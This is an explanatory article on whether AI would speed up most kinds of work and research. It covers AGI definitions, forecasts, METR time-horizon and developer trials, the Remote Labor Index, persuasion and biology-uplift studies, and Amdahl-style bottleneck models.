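# Whether AI speeds up most kinds of work, and what that does to the pace of technological progress

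## What the prediction says and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost all the work people can do. Many AI researchers and company heads, and some economists, expect that AGI would speed up nearly every kind of work, including scientific research, and that technology would then advance by decades within a few years. Others expect a much smaller effect, or a large one much later. They disagree partly about AI and partly about how much research more workers could do in parallel and how much has to wait for something else.

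The reasoning starts from differences between software and people. Raising and training a good chemist takes about twenty-five years and produces one chemist. An AI system with the same skill is a set of files. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, explains that the operator can therefore copy the system exactly, including its memory, pause and restart it, and run it faster on better computers, and that the copies can share what each has learned. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, pictured millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

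One million copies of an AI working at ten times human speed would do roughly the work of ten million people, or about forty million if the people work forty-hour weeks and the copies run nonstop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the current number of human researchers at roughly ten million.

The rest of the prediction is a series of steps, and a forecaster can accept one and doubt the next. Research is a kind of work, so AI would do it too. More research effort would make technology advance faster. Building AI is also research, so AI would build better AI, and the steps would repeat with that better AI.

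### What counts as AGI

How strong the prediction is depends on what the AI can do, and people use "AGI" to mean quite different things. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions into four families, based on the number of tasks a system can do, whether it can learn any intellectual task a human can learn, the abilities it must combine, or a single mechanism behind all intelligence. The number of tasks matters most for a forecast about speed, but it leaves out cost. An AI that did an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's pay would change little. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) separately defines "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

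Definitions of AGI that count tasks differ on how good the AI has to be and whether the tasks include physical work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave an early one in its 2018 charter. The economist Tom Cunningham gives a far more demanding one in *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft essay. Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage, so he writes of "powerful AI" instead. He repeated his definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

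| Source | How good the AI must be | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Not excluded |
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Left out |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks | Left out |
| Amodei | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | No body, but can run robots and laboratory equipment and direct people |
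| Cunningham | Able to do every task any human can do | Counted, through robots |

The last column changes the prediction most. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in its sample of definitions a 2010 test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. An AI could be better at chemistry than every living chemist and still fail this test. *Physical AI* (2026) treats "physical AGI", a system that acts well across many tasks, places and robot bodies without a redesign for each, as a separate goal that has not yet been reached.

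If AI doesn't speed up physical work, much of the economy may keep its old speed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report an extreme case from the growth economist Chad Jones, in which machines do all cognitive labour without limit. That labour makes up roughly a third of GDP, and in his model, where the slowest tasks hold back the rest, output rises by only 50%. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If a third of a job takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes two thirds of the time, so it is 1.5 times as fast.

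Jones's argument is about the output of the whole economy at a single point in time, and research could do better or worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, because these fields can progress a long way through reasoning and simulation. They expect particle physics and drug development to lag, because both depend on slow or expensive experiments.

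By Cunningham's definition, AGI has not arrived if production still has to wait for a step that only people can do. The definition rules out bottlenecks in human work, though not necessarily others. Two economists who define "AGI" differently can therefore forecast opposite effects on growth without disagreeing about any fact.

### Faster tasks, faster output, faster progress

A claim that AI makes research ten times faster can refer to at least three speeds. Suppose a study at a battery laboratory takes ten weeks, with five spent writing code and analyzing data and five spent charging and discharging test cells. If an AI system does the coding and analysis in half a week instead of five, the *task speedup* is 10.

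The cells charge no faster than before, so the study now takes five and a half weeks. If the laboratory does one study after another, it finishes them about 1.8 times as fast. This is the *output speedup*, the speedup across all steps, including the slow ones.

The *pace of progress* is how much the technology itself improves in a calendar year, as a multiple of the pace without AI. Suppose that batteries used to store 5% more energy each year, and that every laboratory in the field buys the same AI system and completes 1.8 times as many studies. Batteries would improve by 9% a year if progress rose in proportion to the number of studies. But some of the extra studies repeat what another group has just found, and others produce smaller gains because the easy ones have already been made. If batteries therefore improve by only 7% a year, the pace of progress is 1.4 times what it was without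 AI.

The numbers don't have to shrink at each step. One study with a very good idea can advance a field more than fifty ordinary ones, and Amodei's forecast relies on such discoveries.

### Work that divides and work that waits

A baker who needs to make a thousand loaves by evening can bring in more ovens and more workers. But to improve the recipe, the baker has to bake a loaf, let it cool, taste it and change something. If each round takes four hours and the recipe needs ten rounds, the work takes forty hours. Adding more bakers won't shorten that if every round depends on how the last loaf tasted.

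The first kind of progress is *parallelizable*, meaning it comes sooner when more workers or machines work at the same time. The second kind is *serial*, meaning each step needs the result of the one before. Most research mixes the two. A hundred bakers could try a hundred variants in the first round and might learn enough to need six rounds instead of ten, but they would still have to work in rounds.

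A baker who thinks a hundred times faster can decide in moments what to change, but the dough takes just as long to rise. Similarly, more copies of an AI system help with research that can be divided, and a faster system helps with thinking that has to be done in sequence, but neither shortens the wait for an experiment to finish.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes a robot factory whose engineers are trying to make its robots more quickly or cheaply. Adding any number of today's engineers, with today's tools, would not double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, does not treat this limit as permanent, because a sufficiently accurate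 simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, making some of the serial work parallel.

### Two meanings of a hundredfold speedup

The question "How long would a hundredfold research speedup take?" can mean how many years it will be until research runs 100 times faster than it would without AI. It can also mean how much calendar time a fixed amount of research would take at that speed. At 100 times the normal pace, a century of research takes one year.

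The two answers have little to do with each other, and the wait for the speedup can easily be longer than the period of fast research that follows. Suppose research keeps its ordinary pace for fifteen years and then becomes a hundred times faster. The world would finish a century's worth of research in about fifteen years and ten months, while a tenfold speedup that began today would finish it in ten years.

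Forecasts often count years from when the AI exists. Amodei's "5-10 years" is counted this way. In 2024, he placed a world without most diseases 7 to 12 years ahead, on what he called an aggressive timeline for AI.

A hundredfold increase in research effort would make research less than a hundred times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively estimate a speedup of about 30 times, which would fit a century of research into a little over three years.

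Even dividing 100 years by 100 assumes that a speedup holds equally well over short and long periods, which Amodei doubts. He is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both require an average speedup of at least a hundredfold. The two cases differ because experiments take a certain amount of time and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times. A two-year delay, for example, would fit inside a ten-year programme but make a one-year programme impossible.

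### What forecasters expect

Amodei's main forecast, made in 2024, is that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries like the gene-editing method CRISPR, with perhaps one major discovery a year. The same few people often make such discoveries, which to him suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. He also thinks many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once. He forecasts no more than a tenfold speedup because factors other than intelligence also limit progress, such as the fixed speed of cells and animals.

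*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the same tenfold figure by a different argument. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a serial chain of insights, then speeding up the routine work can make the whole at most ten times faster. If routine work runs ten times faster, the gain the paper calls plausible, the whole speeds up only about 5.3 times. The 90/10 split is an assumption that fits Amodei's number, not a measurement of how scientists spend their time.

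The predicted period begins when powerful AI arrives. Amodei wrote in 2024 that this could happen as early as 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he thought it might happen within one to two years.

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that advanced AI would likely fit a century of progress in technology as a whole into under ten years. They base this on a calculation that weighs growing research effort against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the last century had run ten times as fast, they write, the Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926 and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. Because their century of progress is an average across fields, they say it could happen with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computing and simulation advanced far enough, so the forecast doesn't imply the cures Amodei hopes for.

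Other heads of AI companies make similar predictions. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that designing a drug might take months or even weeks instead of ten years. In the terms above, that would be an output speedup for one stage of medicine. Agrawal and colleagues add that such people know the technology best, but may be too optimistic about it and raise money more easily when investors expect a lot.

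In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) starts from the tasks that firms will find worth handing to AI over ten years. According to MIT Sloan, the business school of his university, he estimates that these are only about 5% of all tasks and that GDP will gain around 1% over the whole decade. Agrawal and colleagues quote a 2024 version of the paper, which gives upper bounds of 0.90% for GDP and 0.55% for total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from the same labour and capital. Acemoglu leaves out any revolution in science, because large-scale advances of that sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame", which ends in about 2034. His 1% therefore excludes whatever much faster science would be worth.

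Cunningham asks what standard economic models predict if this kind of AGI arrives, which he allows may be centuries away. He starts with 100 million AI workers, each equal to one person, and doubles their number every year. The starting figure is roughly the number of top-end AI chips he expects to exist in 2030. He then uses the textbook formula in which labour earns two thirds of income. He writes in his draft that output would rise by a third each year, but the formula gives about 59% when labour doubles and the stock of machines and buildings stays fixed, so the error understates his case. As that stock grows too, output soon doubles roughly every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

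Cunningham tests this model against the usual objections. Even if the economy took decades to absorb new technology, it might still close 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output each year. After five years of doubling, possible output would be 32 times the starting level, and 3.5% of the gap would be more than the whole economy produced at the start. Regulation would have to hold output further and further below what is possible, while the rewards for evading it grew. A lasting preference for human-made services would change who earns the income, but the supply of everything else would keep doubling. Cunningham writes that he would be very happy if someone talked him out of these conclusions.

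Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect nothing like it. In one of the institute's scenarios for 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or days, which is close to what Cunningham means by AGI. He reads the survey as showing that the experts thought this scenario would add 1.5% to GDP growth over 2025 to 2050, compared with slow progress in AI.

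## How much AI speeds up different kinds of work now

The prediction covers almost every kind of work, but good measurements exist for only a few. In text conversations, AI changes people's minds more than expert human persuaders do, largely because it writes faster. Programmers probably work faster with recent AI, though no trial has established how much faster. Beginners in a biology laboratory gained little from the models of mid-2025. There is hardly any evidence that general-purpose AI speeds up manual work. Most of these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed, because a trial takes months to run and write up.

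### Which tasks AI can do at all

AI can't speed up a task that it fails. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a way to measure which tasks AI can complete. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

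The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how much it speeds them up. A model with a two-hour horizon might need ten minutes or a whole day for a task that takes a person two hours.

To calculate it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. One way to write such a curve is

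p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and k is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/k). If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes half of all sixteen-hour tasks would complete four fifths of four-hour tasks. A flatter curve makes the gap wider.

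The gap matters because few employers can use work that is wrong half the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The best 50% horizons were many times longer by then. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

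METR's uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it had few long ones. It had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model solves most of those 31, METR has almost no failures on long tasks from which to estimate that length, so it called values above 16 hours unreliable with that set.

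Mistakes in the human times also distort the horizons, because they flatten the curve. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30% and raise the 80% horizons by about 20%. It could not rule out that the right corrections were zero or about twice as large.

METR has since updated the measure with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

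Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them.

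Critics think the measure has always favoured such tasks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and few tasks punish a mistake. He also objects that METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans come from a small, unrepresentative group. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart predict.

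Both criticisms affect what we can infer about a job from a long horizon. A programmer's week usually includes finding out what a client wants and waiting for a colleague's answer, so an AI that can complete a well-specified week-long task can't necessarily do all of a programmer's work for a week. The trend is still informative, because METR gave old and new models the same kinds of tasks, and the newer models completed much longer tasks.

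### Programming with and without AI

The best-known trial of AI help for programmers found that it slowed them down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers, who brought 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

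The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. METR also asked economists and AI researchers for forecasts. The economists expected a cut of 39%, and the AI researchers expected 38%.

*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which programmers finished set tasks substantially faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and field studies that also found gains. It also reports that METR attributed the slowdown in its own trial to the extra time developers spent reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. Someone who has known a program for five years may gain little from a suggestion but still have a lot to check. The trial is therefore good evidence about experts working on familiar code in early 2025, but weak evidence about other programmers or later models.

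METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can carry out a whole coding task by themselves. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, a task speedup of about 1.2. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, a speedup of about 1.04. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

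METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150), and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

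Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so their recorded hours are hard to interpret. If an agent needs forty minutes for a task and the developer spends thirty-five of them on something else, the task could be counted as taking forty minutes (the total time) or five (the time the developer spent on it).

The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he left important or daunting tasks out of the study, as well as large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more.

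*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the second trial and estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who gained most. All three are far below a doubling of speed, but developers were most likely to withhold from the trial the tasks that would show a doubling.

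The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also compared the costs of AI and human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The best model was cheaper than people for budgets up to about $3,300, but people did better above that. The human costs are rough estimates. GPT-6 Astra came out after both of the models that did well.

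### Why people report larger gains than trials measure

After the first trial, the developers who had worked 19% slower with AI believed it had made them 20% faster. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so to judge the effect each developer had to imagine how long the work would have taken the other way, which people are evidently bad at.

Technical workers report large gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said they did tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

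The speedup on tasks can differ from the gain in value because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week. With AI, she spends thirty of them on her usual analysis, at her usual speed, and ten on building charts and dashboards that would have taken ninety hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of tasks in forty hours, a threefold speedup. But she would never have spent ninety hours on charts and dashboards without AI. If they are worth as much to her project as twenty hours of analysis, her week has produced the value of fifty hours of analysis, 1.25 times what she would have produced without AI.

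The same objection applies to estimates based on finished code. Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate how long engineers' output would have taken them without AI. It warns that the result is an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents have more than doubled its researchers' output. He assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree.

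METR's own staff, who know the earlier results, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and those who did may be keener on AI than most.

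Surveys report larger gains than trials partly because AI has improved. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys are newer. Survey respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The gap also arises because the trials miss the tasks where AI helps most and the surveys include tasks that hardly matter. For a typical programmer in early 2026, the gain in useful work was probably larger than the 4% to 18% found in the second trial but well below threefold.

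### Office work and freelance projects

Trials between 2020 and 2023 found that AI made customer-support staff and business writers faster, and that less experienced workers gained most. The trials used models no newer than the first version of ChatGPT, so their figures are a poor guide to how much current models speed up work.

More recent research on office work mostly measures whether AI's output is good enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. It found that AI mostly improves gradually at many tasks together, rather than mastering one narrow group of tasks after another in sudden jumps. This supports the "almost every kind" part of the prediction for text-based work, although an acceptable draft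 saves time only if checking it takes less time than writing it.

In OpenAI's GDPval test, industry experts compare AI's work on professional tasks with a human professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us*, expect better results on such tests to go along with more practical usefulness. They caution that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model leads the field in professional work, but it is describing its own product.

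The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because it uses whole commissions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed for pay, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and 3D models. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human reviewers compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The share that passes is called the *automation rate*.

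When the index came out, the best AI agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Each project could run for up to 24 hours, with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Scale Labs' leaderboard ranks Fable 5 first and has no score for GPT-6 Astra.

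An automation rate of 15.8% would not speed up a freelancer much on its own. If her projects were equally long, the automated ones took no time and the rest took as long as before, she would finish her work about 1.2 times as fast. Checking every AI delivery to find the good ones would reduce that gain. But she might also save hours by repairing a flawed floor plan instead of drawing a new one, which the index doesn't count.

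Identifying the good deliveries is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers had accepted 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Noticing this requires opening the model in design software, which current AI does poorly.

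METR's time horizon doesn't apply to the projects in the Remote Labor Index, because models do no worse on the ones that took people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Extending the time horizon from hours to weeks to months is therefore little help in predicting when AI will be able to do an architect's or a composer's work.

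### Persuasion

AI showed its clearest advantage in experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The AI models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6.

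The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
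|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under those limits. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Most of the AI's advantage here therefore comes from writing fast, and better arguments seem to add little.

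In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and the median political conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is more time than most voters would give a campaign. The result is strong evidence about text conversations, but it doesn't cover a salesperson in a shop or a doctor the patient has known for years.

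### Laboratory and manual work

In biology, AI has helped much more with computer-based tasks than with lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on questions and coding tasks of the first kind. Their accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had internet access, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The core work was three successive tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus.

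Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

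AI showed signs of speeding up one task, growing cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though that difference could still be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. AI was good at giving step-by-step instructions for this task. In assembling DNA, the AI group ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because AI often gave them the wrong sequences and ingredients.

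Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model. A beginner who has never seen healthy cells under a microscope may learn more from a video than from a description. Newer models might do better, particularly those built for biology. A trained biologist could spot a wrong sequence that a beginner would follow, so the trial can't show how much AI speeds up professional research. It does show that a model's high score on written biology questions is a poor guide to how much it helps in the lab.

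There is much less evidence on manual work. Factory robots have sped up welding and painting for decades, but engineers set each one up for a fixed job, so a robot that welds car doors can't do a plumber's work. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, and nobody has run a trial like METR's or Hong's of whether general-purpose AI makes builders or cleaners faster.

The limited measurements available suggest that current AI is weak at the skills such work needs. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems in early 2026 still struggled to count the objects in an image and to reason about physical space. METR (2026) notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models see poorly. It also gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world,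 a task close to Wozniak's test for AGI.

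## Why faster tasks do not make finished work equally faster

Trials of programmers and laboratory beginners mostly measure task speedups. Amdahl's law is the usual way to work out the output speedup, which also counts the slow steps. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967 about computers with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time.

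Suppose a job takes one unit of time and AI does a share p of it s times as fast. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

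When AI does 90% of a job 100 times as fast as people, the whole job goes only 9.2 times as fast, because the other 10% now takes up 92% of the time. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the total speedup only to 10 times, but having it do 99% of the job at 100 times human speed would raise the total to 50 times. To speed up the whole job 100 times, an AI 1,000 times as fast as people would have to do 99.1% of it.

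The law assumes that the steps follow one another. If a battery laboratory writes its analysis code during the five weeks its test cells spend charging and discharging, the study takes five weeks, and faster coding saves no time. The law also assumes that each finished job needs as much of every step as before. Teams can often change that, and their gain then depends on whether doing more of a fast step can make up for doing less of a slow one.

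### When a cheap step can replace a slow one

Suppose AI makes it 100 times cheaper to simulate a battery. If simulations can replace physical tests, engineers will run far more simulations and test fewer cells. If they can't, extra simulations will be of little use, and engineers will spend the savings on testing.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily people replace one input with another. When an input's price falls 1% relative to another's, the ratio of the amount used of the first to the second rises by about σ%. When the relative price falls to a hundredth, that ratio rises by a factor of 100^σ. At σ = 2 this factor is 10,000, so relative spending on the cheaper input rises a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5 it is only ten, so relative spending falls to a tenth.

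If σ stays constant and a team divides its effort in the best possible way, a standard formula gives the total gain:

total gain = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

The share of effort that the step took before the speedup is p. Setting σ to 0 turns the formula back into Amdahl's law. The formula doesn't work at exactly σ = 1, where the gain is s^p instead. The table shows the results for a step that took half of a team's effort and became 100 times faster.

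| Elasticity of substitution | Total gain | Share of effort the cheap step takes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 50.5 | 99% |

If the elasticity is above 1, the team moves its effort towards the step that became faster and gains a lot. If it is below 1, a team that skips any step produces nothing, and the team gains most by moving its effort to the slow step. Even if the faster step took no time, the gain would be limited to fourfold at an elasticity of 0.5.

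People can't always move their effort from one task to another. A programmer who no longer has to write code can review it instead, but she can't take over a chemist's experiments.

### The weak-links argument

The growth economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to the whole economy. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the slowest ones limit total output, however well machines do the rest. The economist Michael Kremer made a related argument in 1993, which he named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

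Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, calculate the limit for a stage of production in which AI supplies an unlimited amount of one input while people supply a fixed amount of the other:

maximum gain = (1 − w)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The weight w measures how strongly output initially responds to the AI's input. If w is 0.5, 1% more of that input raises output by about 0.5%. With a weight of one third and an elasticity of 0.5, output can grow by at most a factor of 1.5. This matches the 50% rise in output that Charles Jones finds when machines do all cognitive labour. With an elasticity of 0.25, the maximum would fall to about 1.14.

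The formula applies only while σ is below 1 and people still do some essential work. A critic of the weak-links argument can therefore accept the algebra and still expect explosive growth if AI eventually does every essential task.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a research field would advance for the same money. His answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. "Machines" in his model include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

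About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Suppose all of this pays for machine tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines become infinitely productive. If a laboratory left its spending on people unchanged, its research would go 1.5 times as fast. But it would no longer need to spend a third of its budget on machines, and moving that money to people would pay for 1.5 times as much human work. Together these changes would make research 2.25 times as fast.

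A more realistic assumption is that AI can perform only half of the machine tasks, because a brilliant AI does not make a telescope or a building cheaper. Research then goes only 1.44 times as fast, even if AI is infinitely productive.

Research speeds up much more when machines also take over tasks from researchers. With infinitely productive machines, the maximum speedup is 4 if they take over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 if they take over half, and 225 if they take over 90%. With finite productivity, research would go about ten times as fast if machines took over 80% of the human tasks and became ten times as productive, or if they took over 60% and became about a hundred times as productive.

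Jones bases the elasticity of 0.5 partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which he and a co-author found strong bottlenecks everywhere. That study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up one task does little for a field, but weaker evidence about the effect of an AI that could do most of an economist's tasks.

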